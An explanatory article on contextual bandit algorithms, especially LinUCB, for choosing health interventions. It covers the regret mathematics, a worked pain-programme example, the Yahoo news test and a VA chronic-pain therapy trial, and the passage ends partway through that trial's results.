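# Contextual bandits with upper confidence bounds for choosing health interventions: exploration, context and the risk of harmful suggestions

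## What is a contextual bandit, and why would a health programme use one?

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses from a list of options. Each time, it uses some facts about a user to pick one option, then receives a score for the result. It learns only from the result of the option it picked, and it is designed to maximise the total score. Websites use such algorithms to choose advertisements and news stories. Some health programmes use them to choose which exercise, message or form of counselling a person gets next.

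The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In the original problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines and can find out which one pays best only by playing. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each pull. Michael Woodroofe wrote the first paper on that version in 1979 with clinical trials in mind, according to the survey *From Ads to Interventions*. Langford and Zhang coined the term "contextual bandit" in 2008, and by then most of the interest came from internet companies. Health researchers took up the method again once phones and wristbands could supply the data.

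### The loop

HeartSteps is a phone app for people who have had a cardiac event and been through cardiac rehabilitation. It aims to get them moving more, and it can send an activity suggestion at any of five times a day. Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, treated the choice of when to send one as a contextual bandit problem. Each round has three steps:

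1. The algorithm receives the context, written $x_t$ for decision number $t$. This is a list of numbers for such things as recent steps, location, weather, time of day and how busy the user's calendar is.
2. It picks an option, $a_t$ (researchers also say "arm", after the slot machine). Here there are two: send a suggestion, or send nothing. Half an hour later it receives the reward, $r_t$, which is the number of steps the user has walked since.
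3. It adds the context, the option and the reward to its record, revises its estimate of what each option yields in each kind of context, and waits for the next decision.

Suppose the app sends a suggestion at three o'clock and the user walks 400 steps. The algorithm has no data on how many steps the user would have walked without it. A weather forecaster learns whether it rained whatever the forecast was, but the algorithm gets data only on the option it chose. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a review by Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), explains that statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The algorithm can estimate the missing outcome from similar moments when it sent nothing. Because its data depend on its own past choices, the estimate is poor if it has rarely sent nothing at such moments, and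 stays poor until it does so more often.

### Regret, and the case for exploring

Researchers judge a bandit by its regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option for each context. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it over $T$ decisions as

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t(a_t^*)-r_t(a_t)\,\big]$$

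Here $r_t(a)$ is the reward that option $a$ would bring at decision $t$, $a_t$ is the option the algorithm picked, $a_t^*$ is the option with the highest expected reward at that moment, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. If a suggestion on a dry afternoon adds 50 steps on average, every dry afternoon without one adds 50 to the regret. An algorithm that keeps making the same mistake has regret that grows in proportion to $T$. The usual standard of success is regret that grows more slowly than $T$, because the average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero. Researchers use regret in proofs and simulations, where they know the true effect of every option. Nobody can calculate it in a running programme, because the results of the options the algorithm passed over are missing.

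A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average result so far, can get stuck on the worse option. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) repeats the standard example, in which there are two options, each reward is either 1 or 0, and the algorithm starts by trying each option once. If the better option returns 0 and the worse one returns 1, the algorithm never tries the better option again, because the worse option's average always stays above 0. If one reminder gets a response 60% of the time and another 40%, this unlucky start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The programme then loses an average of 0.2 responses per decision for as long as it runs.

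Starting with more data lowers the risk but does not remove it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures still have a substantial probability even when the greedy rule starts with many samples. Slivkins and colleagues attribute the failures to a "decoy", a false model of the rewards in which the wrong option is best, but which is correct about that option's own rewards. An algorithm using this model picks the wrong option, receives the rewards the model predicted, and so keeps picking it.

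The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option that does not look best in order to learn about it. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the current user bears the waste and the risk of exploration, while later users get most of the benefit.

The two-option example does not settle how much exploration a health programme needs. With context, the greedy rule sometimes does well. Slivkins and colleagues prove that it succeeds when rewards are a weighted sum of the context features and the contexts are varied enough. Roughly, a varied group of users leads the algorithm to try different options anyway. The rule may fail when the contexts are too much alike. The number of decisions also matters. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, studied yes-or-no rewards over a fixed number of decisions, without context. They split the regret of a greedy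 rule into a one-off loss from trying the options and a loss from getting stuck, which equals the number of decisions times the probability of getting stuck times the loss per decision. For the two reminders above, the unlucky start loses about three responses on average over 100 decisions, and about 320 over 10,000. They then made the greedy rule slower to give up on an option by adding some imaginary past trials to each option's record. In their simulations, the adjusted rule matched or beat leading exploring algorithms, including Thompson sampling. A twelve-week programme with a few decisions a day may be closer to 100 decisions than to 10,000, so the textbook case for exploring, which assumes an endless run, does not automatically apply.

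### Three ways to explore

Most of the time, epsilon-greedy picks the option that looks best, but on a small fixed share of decisions, called epsilon, it picks one at random. The random picks do not depend on past results, so they are as likely to land on an option with a long record of failure as on one with hardly any record.

Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data. The algorithm keeps a spread of plausible values for each option, draws one value from each spread and picks the option with the highest draw. As results come in, the spreads narrow and the algorithm picks weak options less often.

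An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm estimates the highest expected reward that is still plausible for each option given the data, then picks the option with the highest upper bound. Rabbi, Klasnja and colleagues explain in *Optimizing mHealth Interventions with a Bandit* that this bound can be high because the option has done well or because the algorithm has little data on it. If the bound is too high for a poor option, trying that option produces low rewards, which bring the bound down. By contrast, Lu, Xu and Tewari (2021) note in *Bandit Algorithms for Precision Medicine* that an algorithm that assumed the worst about little-tried options would never gather the data needed to correct its mistakes.

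Rabbi and colleagues simulated a UCB algorithm for an invented user called Jane, whose app shows her five of ten activity suggestions each morning. The algorithm chose suggestions at random for two weeks and then used the upper confidence bounds. In weeks seven and eight, averaged over 200 runs, it showed her best suggestion, a walk with a friend or the dog, on 13.8 of the 14 days. It also suggested swimming laps on 2.4 of those days, although the simulated Jane never swims.

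### Just-in-time adaptive interventions

Much of the health interest in bandits comes from just-in-time adaptive interventions. These programmes aim to give a person the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to changes in the person's state and surroundings. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, which sets out their design principles, stresses that a person's state can change quickly and unexpectedly.

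*Missing data in microrandomized trials* uses a study of people giving up smoking to describe the parts of such a programme. At a decision point every two waking hours, the phone can prompt an easy coping strategy, prompt a more demanding one, or stay silent. In a bandit's terms, these are the options, and the self-reported stress that guides the choice is the context. The reward is the short-term outcome, which is whether the person has used a coping strategy in the past hour. The bandit has to learn a decision rule that uses stress to choose the option with the best expected reward. The programme's long-term goal is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

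These health programmes make many decisions, which a bandit needs in order to learn. In one systematic review, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, 11 studies had a decision point every minute, another 21 seemed to use similarly short intervals, and 11 decided somewhere between several times a day and once a day. Results also come back quickly. HeartSteps has its step count after half an hour, in time for the next decision, whereas a heart attack avoided five years later would be too late a reward to use. A bandit can also adapt to differences between people and between their days, which no designer could fully cover with rules written in advance. Rabbi and colleagues imagine Jane, who can do yard work only at weekends and welcomes a reminder to walk the dog when the weather is good.

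None of this shows that adapting improves health. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, regardless of how the suggestions were chosen, and found "preliminary promise" in an immature body of evidence. It called for more direct comparisons with simpler programmes that do not adapt.

### What a programme could use instead

The simplest alternative is a fixed rule, such as "if reported stress is above seven, send the breathing exercise". Experts write the rule beforehand, anyone can read and check it, and it stays the same for every user. Lei and colleagues observed in 2017 that most just-in-time interventions in trials used fixed rules. Because a fixed rule doesn't adjust to results, it can remain wrong for a particular user indefinitely. It also never sends an intervention just to see what happens.

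In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers act on the results only when the trial is over. They assign options by chance, usually in proportions set at the start, so that they can estimate each effect with enough precision. A bandit shifts its choices towards whatever seems to be working as results come in. Fewer people then get the weaker option, but the bandit collects little data on the options it has dropped. Standard statistical methods also suit such data poorly, because each choice depended on earlier results. Lu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running a randomised trial first and a bandit in the next version of the app.

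Full reinforcement learning, the wider family to which bandits belong, also estimates how a choice now will change the situation at later decisions, but a standard contextual bandit leaves this out. Lei and colleagues explicitly assume that a suggestion affects the reward that follows it but not later contexts. They think this fits many just-in-time programmes, whose effects designers expect to be brief. An algorithm with less to learn can also adapt on less data, and Švihrová and colleagues prefer bandits for that reason in the early weeks, when an app has little data on its users and can easily lose them. The assumption is still false in some ordinary cases, because people grow used to prompts and start to ignore them. If a message produces 200 extra steps today but leads the user to mute the app next week, the bandit records it as a success.

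### Ineffective and unsuitable suggestions

Jane's swimming suggestion was ineffective. It took up one of five places on the morning's list, and she ignored it, but it had no other effect. An unsuitable suggestion is one that can be expected to harm this user in this context. The same advice to swim laps alone would be unsuitable for someone with uncontrolled seizures.

Under that definition, whether a suggestion is suitable depends on both the user and the moment. Švihrová and colleagues give the example of a reminder to walk more that arrives while the user is driving. They worry that it would put the user off and damage trust in the system. It could also distract the driver, though the same message would be harmless an hour later. Suitability also depends on the expected outcome rather than the actual one, so a dangerous suggestion is unsuitable even if the user ignores it, and a sensible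 walk is still a suitable suggestion if it happens to end in a freak accident. Sometimes the only suitable option is to send nothing, which is one reason to keep "no intervention" on the list, as Švihrová and colleagues recommend.

The mathematics of bandits does not make this distinction. Li and colleagues developed their algorithm for the front page of Yahoo, where a click on a story counted as 1 and no click as 0. On that scale, a poor choice could at worst waste a place on the page. One missed click is much like another, the reader can move on to the next story, and a site with millions of visits can easily make up an early loss. In that setting, it is reasonable to add up the losses in a single total, as regret does.

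The harm from a fall or a worsening of someone's depression can last, and it can change what is safe for that person afterwards. Extra steps walked by other users do not make up for it. It may also not be recorded as a large loss, because a user who ignores a suggestion to exercise and a user who is hurt following it can both show zero steps in the next half hour. A proof that regret stays small limits the total reward lost across all decisions, but not the harm that any one suggestion can do or how much harm falls on the same person.

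## How does an upper confidence bound rank the options for one user?

An option's upper confidence bound, or score, is its estimated expected reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Versions of the UCB algorithm calculate these two parts differently, and the simplest version ignores context.

### The rule without context

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule called UCB1 for rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm tries each option once. After that, it picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

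$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and $t$ is the number of decisions so far.

The bonus comes from a standard inequality about averages. If an option's true expected reward is $\mu$, the probability that the average of $n$ results falls short of $\mu$ by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-2nc^2}$. When $c$ is the bonus, this bound becomes $1/t^4$, which is one in 100 million at the hundredth decision. The score is therefore very unlikely to be below $\mu$.

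Suppose that after 100 decisions a programme has sent one reminder 80 times, with a 60% response rate, and another 20 times, with a 40% response rate. The first scores 0.6 + 0.339 = 0.939 and the second 0.4 + 0.679 = 1.079, so the algorithm sends the second. If the second reminder's average stays near 0.4, about a dozen more tries bring its score below the first one's. The $\ln t$ in the bonus slowly raises the score of an unused option, so the algorithm eventually returns to it, but less and less often.

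Auer and his co-authors proved that the expected regret after $T$ decisions is at most

$$8\sum_{a}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_a\Delta_a$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the best option's expected reward and that of option $a$, and the sums run over the options that are not the best. For the two reminders, if their true response rates are also 60% and 40%, the gap is 0.2. The bound is then about 369 lost responses over 10,000 decisions, while always sending the worse reminder would lose 2,000. Over 100 decisions the bound is 185, although the most anyone could lose is 20, so for a short programme it provides no information. Auer and colleagues also tried a smaller bonus that takes account of how much each option's rewards vary. It did substantially better in nearly all their simulations, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

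### Adding context

UCB1 keeps one average for each option, so it treats a good day and a bad day alike. A separate average for every kind of context would soon run out of data, because ten yes-or-no facts already make 1,024 kinds. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues developed for Yahoo, assumes instead that expected reward is a weighted sum of the context features:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid x_t,a]=x_t^\top\theta_a$$

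Here $\theta_a$ is a list of unknown weights for option $a$, one for each feature, and $x_t^\top\theta_a$ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. In the basic "disjoint" model, every option has its own weights, and the results of one option don't affect the estimates for another.

The algorithm estimates the weights by ridge regression. For each option, it finds the $\theta$ that minimises

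$$\sum_{s}\big(r_s-x_s^\top\theta\big)^2+\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the past trials of that option. The first part measures how badly the weights fit the rewards. The second is a penalty on large weights, which pulls them towards zero when there is little data and ensures that there is always exactly one answer, even for an option with no trials. Setting the derivative to zero gives

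$$\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a,\qquad A_a=I+\sum_s x_sx_s^\top,\qquad b_a=\sum_s r_sx_s$$

The matrix $A_a$ records the contexts in which the algorithm has tried the option. The vector $b_a$ combines those contexts with the rewards that followed. The identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, comes from the penalty.

The score of option $a$ in context $x$ is

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$$

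The first term is the estimate and the second is the uncertainty bonus. If the only feature is a constant 1, then $A_a$ is $n_a+1$ and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n_a+1}$, which shrinks as the number of trials grows, much as the UCB1 bonus does. With more features, the bonus depends on the number of trials in similar contexts, so the same option can have a small bonus in one context and a large one in another.

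Li and colleagues also give a Bayesian interpretation, in which $\hat\theta_a$ and $A_a^{-1}$ are the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over the weights, given the data. The square root is then the standard deviation of the expected reward, and $\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations the algorithm adds to its estimate.

### LinUCB, line by line

The whole algorithm is short:

1. The designers set $\alpha$, the only input.
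2. At each decision, the algorithm reads the context $x_t$.
3. For any option that is new, it sets $A_a=I$ and $b_a=0$.
4. For every option, it computes the weights $\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a$.
5. For every option, it computes the score, which is the estimate plus the bonus.
6. It picks the option with the highest score, breaking ties arbitrarily, and receives the reward $r_t$.
7. For the option it picked, it adds $x_tx_t^\top$ to $A_a$ and $r_tx_t$ to $b_a$. It leaves the records of all other options as they are.

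Except when options tie, the algorithm always makes the same choice given the same records and context, whereas epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling may not. The bonus has no $\ln t$ term, so an option's score in a given context changes only when the algorithm picks that option. The calculation needs little enough computing power for a phone app with a modest list of features, and staff can add or remove options while it runs. A new option starts with an estimate of zero and a large bonus.

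### A worked example

A hypothetical programme for people with long-term pain has two options, a breathing exercise and an interval workout. The context is $x=(1,z)$, where $z$ is 1 during a pain flare and 0 on an ordinary day. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha=1$.

The programme has tried breathing 20 times on ordinary days and 5 times in flares, with a mean reward of 0.5 in both. It has tried the workout 20 times on ordinary days, with a mean of 0.45, and never in a flare.

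With this context, the top left entry of $A$ is one plus the number of trials, the bottom right entry is one plus the number of trials in flares, and the other two entries are the number of trials in flares. The entries of $b$ are the total reward and the total reward in flares. For breathing:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}26&5\\5&6\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}12.5\\2.5\end{pmatrix},\quad A^{-1}=\frac{1}{131}\begin{pmatrix}6&-5\\-5&26\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat\theta=\begin{pmatrix}0.477\\0.019\end{pmatrix}$$

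For the workout:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}21&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}9\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1/21&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat\theta=\begin{pmatrix}0.429\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

On an ordinary day $x=(1,0)$, so the estimate is the first weight and the bonus is the square root of the top left entry of $A^{-1}$. In a flare $x=(1,1)$, so the estimate is the sum of both weights and the bonus is the square root of the sum of all four entries. The four entries sum to 22/131, or 0.168, for breathing and to 1/21 + 1, or 1.048, for the workout.

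| Context | Option | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Breathing | 0.477 | 0.214 | **0.691** |
| Ordinary day | Workout | 0.429 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| Pain flare | Breathing | 0.496 | 0.410 | 0.906 |
| Pain flare | Workout | 0.429 | 1.024 | **1.452** |

On an ordinary day the bonuses are almost equal, and breathing ranks first because its estimate is higher. During a flare breathing still has the higher estimate, but the workout's bonus is two and a half times as large, so the algorithm suggests the workout.

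The workout's estimate is the same in both rows. It has no trials in flares, so the penalty keeps its flare weight at exactly zero, and the model predicts that a flare makes no difference. The lack of data affects only the bonus. More workouts on ordinary days would hardly reduce the bonus in a flare, because they shrink the 1/21 but not the 1. After 1,000 of them, it would still be just above 1.

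The winning score of 1.452 is also higher than any possible reward, because the formula doesn't limit scores to the reward scale. Capping scores at 1 would still leave the workout ahead.

### Choosing α

Li and colleagues give a formula for $\alpha$. If an option's rewards are independent of one another given the contexts, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is within $\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$ of the true expected reward, where

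$$\alpha=1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}$$

For $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha = 1+\sqrt{\ln(40)/2} \approx 2.36$. With this value, the workout ranks first during a flare, with a score of 2.842 against 1.463.

In practice people usually tune $\alpha$ instead. One reason is that the formula is designed to make the interval cover the true value, not to earn the most reward. Li and colleagues warn that the value it gives may be "conservatively large". As they increased $\alpha$ on one day of Yahoo data, clicks on the visits used for exploring often rose and then fell, because too little exploration missed good stories and too much wasted visits on poor ones.

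The 95% guarantee does not hold for 2.36 in a running programme. A bandit's rewards are not independent in the way the formula requires, because earlier rewards influence which option the algorithm tries next. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list the 2010 paper among several that mistakenly assumed this independence.

The units of the reward also affect the ranking. If a programme switched from rewards between 0 and 1 to raw step counts, the estimates would be in the hundreds while the bonuses stayed around 1. The algorithm would then be almost purely greedy, unless the designers rescaled the rewards or raised $\alpha$ to match.

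Published values of $\alpha$ vary a good deal. Van Emden and Kaptein (2018) set the default to 1 in *contextual*, their software package for testing bandits, but used 0.2 when they repeated part of the Yahoo test. Both values give the same rankings in the worked example, where the workout comes first in a flare for any $\alpha$ above about 0.11, and breathing comes first on ordinary days unless $\alpha$ is above about 11.5. Li's team had 4.7 million events from a single day for tuning $\alpha$, but a new health programme has no comparable data.

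### Confidence sets that allow for the algorithm's own choices

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, derived a multiplier that does hold when the data depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. They first split the error of the estimate into a part due to noise in the rewards and a part due to the ridge penalty. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then shows that the total error is at most $\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}$, the same square root as in LinUCB, times a factor that does not depend on $x$. The hard step is to limit the noise part for every decision at once, however the algorithm came to choose its options. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the factor never exceeds

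$$w_t=R\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac{\det A_t}{\det(\lambda I)}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$$

$R$ measures the size of the noise, $S$ is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty, which is 1 in LinUCB. The determinant $\det A_t$ grows as trials accumulate, so the multiplier rises slowly.

The weight vectors within this limit form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, called the confidence set. The algorithm picks the option and the weight vector in this set that together give the highest reward. This is the same as ranking options by the LinUCB score with $w_t$ in place of $\alpha$. In the worked example, rewards between 0 and 1 allow $R=1/2$. If $S$ is 1 and each option has its own 5% error rate, the multiplier is 2.65 for breathing and 2.50 for the workout, which leaves the ranking in a flare unchanged.

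With these sets, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the regret after any number of decisions $T$ is at most

$$4\sqrt{Td\ln\!\Big(\lambda+\frac{TL}{d}\Big)}\left(\sqrt{\lambda}\,S+R\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta+d\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{TL}{\lambda d}\Big)}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $L$ limits the squared length of the context vector. Apart from logarithms, this grows with $d\sqrt T$, more slowly than $T$ itself. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved a bound of order $\sqrt{Td}$, up to logarithms, for a UCB algorithm choosing from a fixed number of options. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than that order in general.

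The constants in the bound are large, though. Two options with two features each make four weights. If $S$ is again 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is about 1,370 for a person who receives five suggestions a day for twelve weeks, which is 420 decisions. The person can lose at most 1 per decision, or 420 in total. The bound drops below this maximum possible loss only after more than 9,000 decisions.

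The proof also assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, which is true of any reward on a bounded scale, such as a pain rating from 0 to 10. It assumes that the contexts, weights and expected rewards are bounded, and that the true weights stay the same over time.

Linearity is the hardest assumption to meet in a health programme. With a single yes-or-no feature it holds automatically, because any two averages fit a line. If the designers add a second feature for a bad night's sleep, the model adds the effect of a flare to the effect of poor sleep. It then cannot represent a workout that is tolerable after either but very bad after both, unless the designers include the combination as a separate feature. Without that feature, more data narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong weights, and no value of $\alpha$ corrects this.

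Regret can be low without a valid confidence set. In *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026) treated $\alpha$ as a number that can be chosen freely. They proved that regret grows more slowly than $T$ for any $\alpha$ above zero, provided that the set of possible actions has a smoothly curved boundary, like a ball. In their simulation on a ten-dimensional ball, regret was lowest at a quarter of the valid width. At that width, the confidence set did not contain the true weights in about three quarters of the rounds, but regret was about 40% lower than with the valid set.

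A set of separate interventions does not form a smooth curve. For a diamond-shaped set of actions, where the best choice is always a corner, Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that a small $\alpha$ can leave the algorithm permanently stuck on a worse option. In one case this happened in about half of all runs for every $\alpha$ up to 3/16. Their proof therefore does not show that health programmes can generally set $\alpha$ close to zero.

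### Sharing data between options

The disjoint model learns about every option from scratch, which is slow when the menu is long. Li and colleagues therefore also describe a hybrid model,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid x_t,a]=z_{t,a}^\top\beta+x_{t,a}^\top\theta_a$$

in which the weights $\beta$ are common to all options and the weights $\theta_a$ belong to one. The shared features $z_{t,a}$ can describe the user and the option together, such as "a demanding exercise during a flare". Poor results from one demanding exercise in a flare would then lower the estimates for the others. The algorithm fits all the weights in one ridge regression and computes the bonus from the combined records, so a trial of one option can shrink the bonus of another.

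How much this helps depends on what the options share. If the designers of the pain programme give each option its own basic level but use one common weight for flares, the five breathing trials in flares also count as evidence about the workout. The workout's bonus in a flare then falls from 1.024 to 0.496, and its estimate rises from 0.429 to 0.448. The workout still comes first, but its lead is small, at 0.944 to 0.906.

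The workout's bonus is smaller only because of the assumption that a flare changes the reward of both options by the same amount. Breathing works as well in a flare as on an ordinary day, so the model predicts that the workout does too. Few clinicians would accept that prediction, and the data contain no workouts during flares that could correct it. A shared weight for demanding exercises would avoid the problem, but the workout's bonus would stay large until the programme had tried some demanding exercise during a flare.

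### The Yahoo test

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records from the Yahoo front page in May 2009. For a random share of visits, Yahoo had shown a story picked at random from a pool chosen by its editors, and had recorded whether the visitor clicked. The researchers ran each algorithm on these visits one by one. If the algorithm picked the story the visitor had actually seen, they counted the result and used it to update the algorithm. Otherwise they skipped the visit. Because Yahoo had picked the stories at random, this method gives an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have done on live visitors, as long as visits are independent of one another. With 20 stories in the pool, the method uses about one visit in 20.

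In the best-known result, disjoint LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored context, on a dataset of over 33 million events. This figure covers the main "deployment" traffic, where the page always showed the story with the highest current estimate, with no bonus added. It therefore reflects how good the estimates were after LinUCB had explored on other visits. On those exploring visits, LinUCB's lead was 24.2%.

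Most of the gain in deployment came from using context. Epsilon-greedy with the same user features got 10.8% more clicks than epsilon-greedy without them, while UCB did no better than epsilon-greedy when neither used context. The hybrid model was most useful when data were scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, it gained 20.1% over context-free epsilon-greedy, compared with 12% for the disjoint model.

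Some of these findings did not hold when van Emden and Kaptein ran the algorithms for longer on about 37 million of the Yahoo events. After one day, their results resembled the original ones. Over eight days, with the algorithms learning from 1% of the data, the disjoint model overtook the hybrid one, and context-free epsilon-greedy overtook context-free UCB. LinUCB still beat the context-free methods. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using context than for any one way of exploring. It measured only clicks on news stories, so it is not evidence about health.

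### What a high place in the ranking means

In the pain programme, breathing ranks first on an ordinary day because it has had slightly better results, while the workout ranks first during a flare because the programme has never tried it in one. Since each option's score is a single number, the ranking doesn't show which of these reasons put an option first.

Subtracting the bonus as well as adding it gives a range of 0.086 to 0.906 for breathing in a flare, and −0.595 to 1.452 for the workout. The workout's range covers every possible reward, so the data are consistent with it being either excellent or worthless. LinUCB compares only the upper ends of the ranges. A rule that compared the lower ends would choose breathing, and some constrained versions of the algorithm do take the lower end into account.

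Suggesting the workout makes sense for learning. Li and colleagues note that the quantity under the square root also determines how much a trial would reduce the uncertainty about an option's weights. By that measure, one workout during a flare would give about 4.6 times as much information as one more breathing exercise. But the formula suggests the workout without predicting that it would help more, and it has no term for the harm the trial might do to the person.

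Someone who sees only the order of the list could easily read it as such a prediction. A clinician reviewing the suggestions would need to see the two parts of each score separately: an estimate of 0.429 plus a bonus of 1.024 for the workout, and an estimate of 0.496 plus a bonus of 0.410 for breathing.

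## What happened when LinUCB chose the care of patients with pain?

John Piette, a health researcher at the University of Michigan and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has led two programmes in which an algorithm decided each week how much human contact a patient with pain would get. One provided psychological therapy to veterans with chronic back pain. The other, PowerED, was meant to reduce opioid misuse among people who had recently visited an emergency department. In both, the options ranged from a recorded telephone session to a live call with a therapist or counsellor. The designers wanted to save staff time as well as help patients.

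### The therapy programme for veterans

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for pain teaches skills such as relaxation and pacing. The VA recommends ten weekly hour-long sessions, but in one survey half of its facilities had no psychological service for pain. Some people improve after a session or two, while others need the full course. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned trial of a cheaper arrangement, in which an algorithm would move patients to shorter sessions when they were progressing well enough and back to longer ones when they were not.

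Every patient would begin with a full session by telephone. From the second week, the algorithm would choose among three options:

- a full session with a therapist, which lasted an hour in the plan and 45 minutes in the trial itself
- a 15-minute call with a therapist, which covered the same material in compressed form
- a recorded session, with two to five minutes of feedback that the therapist had recorded after reviewing the patient's latest reports

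Those reports came from short automated calls. Each day, patients used the phone keypad to enter their pedometer step count, how well they had practised their skills and how much pain had interfered with their activities.

The protocol by Piette and colleagues specifies LinUCB as the algorithm and step counts as the reward. They chose steps because a pedometer measures them objectively and because the therapy aims directly at getting people to move more. Under this reward, a patient who walked further in worsening pain would have counted as a success. By the time of the trial, the reward had changed to a weekly score that combined steps with pain-related interference, according to Healio's news account of the results, *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022). Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven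 Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, a reanalysis that Piette co-wrote, that half of the score came from the change in steps and half from two questions about how much pain had interfered with general activity and enjoyment of life.

The trial team also subtracted an amount for staff time from the reward. Gajane and colleagues report a deduction of 0.02 for a 15-minute call and 0.06 for a 45-minute call. Each half of the reward runs from 0 to 0.5, so if the conversion is linear, one point on the 0-to-10 interference scale is worth 0.05. If a 45-minute call would lower a patient's interference ratings by one point more than a recorded session, with no difference in steps, the algorithm would choose the recorded session once the uncertainty bonuses were small, because the gain of 0.05 is less than the deduction of 0.06. Gajane and colleagues warn that in an extreme case the deduction could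 completely determine the decisions.

### Learning from other patients

One patient supplies at most ten weekly results, far too few to train a bandit. Gajane and colleagues list 11 context features, including sleep, recent change in pain, skill practice and session number. The disjoint version of LinUCB, which has separate weights for each option, would need at least 33 weights for these features. The designers therefore pooled the data, so each patient's results also informed the choices for everyone else.

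The pooled model could still respond to individual differences, because three of the 11 features summarised the patient's own rewards after each type of session, with more weight on recent weeks. If a patient had done badly after recorded sessions, the algorithm could take that into account. But pooling assumes that patients with the same 11 feature values respond in the same way, and an unusual patient would at first get whatever had suited the others.

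Piette and colleagues expected the system to learn slowly. They predicted that early patients would get something close to standard therapy and that later patients would get more of the short and recorded sessions. So they recruited patients over a longer period and put more of them in the adaptive group than in the comparison group.

### Exclusions, expert rules and missing reports

The trial excluded the people at greatest psychiatric risk. Its protocol excludes patients who were suicidal, actively psychotic or severely depressed, and those with dementia. It also excludes people whose bipolar disorder, emotional dysregulation or active substance abuse could interfere with taking part. The registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, has a similar list and defines severe depression as a score of 30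 or more on the Beck Depression Inventory. The results therefore don't apply to such patients, who might have suffered most from losing a therapist's attention.

An expert panel could restrict the algorithm's choices. In the protocol's example of a rule the panel might impose, the system recommends two hour-long sessions if a patient's physical activity falls by more than 20% two weeks in a row, whatever contact the patient had the week before. Such a rule takes the decision away from LinUCB when wrongly choosing a recorded session could do the most harm. The panel planned to meet every quarter, and at other times if a concern arose.

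Missing data also led to more care. Under the plan, patients who did not report their steps or practice would stay in the intensive sessions, in the extreme case having a full therapy session every week. The system would also treat implausible jumps in step counts as missing data. If a patient missed more than half of the daily calls in two weeks, a staff member would phone to find out why.

### Results of the back pain trial

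The trial enrolled 278 patients, 168 of them in the adaptive programme. Therapists offered the others ten 45-minute telephone sessions. The main outcome was the score on the 24-item Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, where higher scores mean greater disability. The trial was designed to show that the adaptive programme was not meaningfully worse than standard therapy, and the protocol set the limit at two points on this questionnaire.

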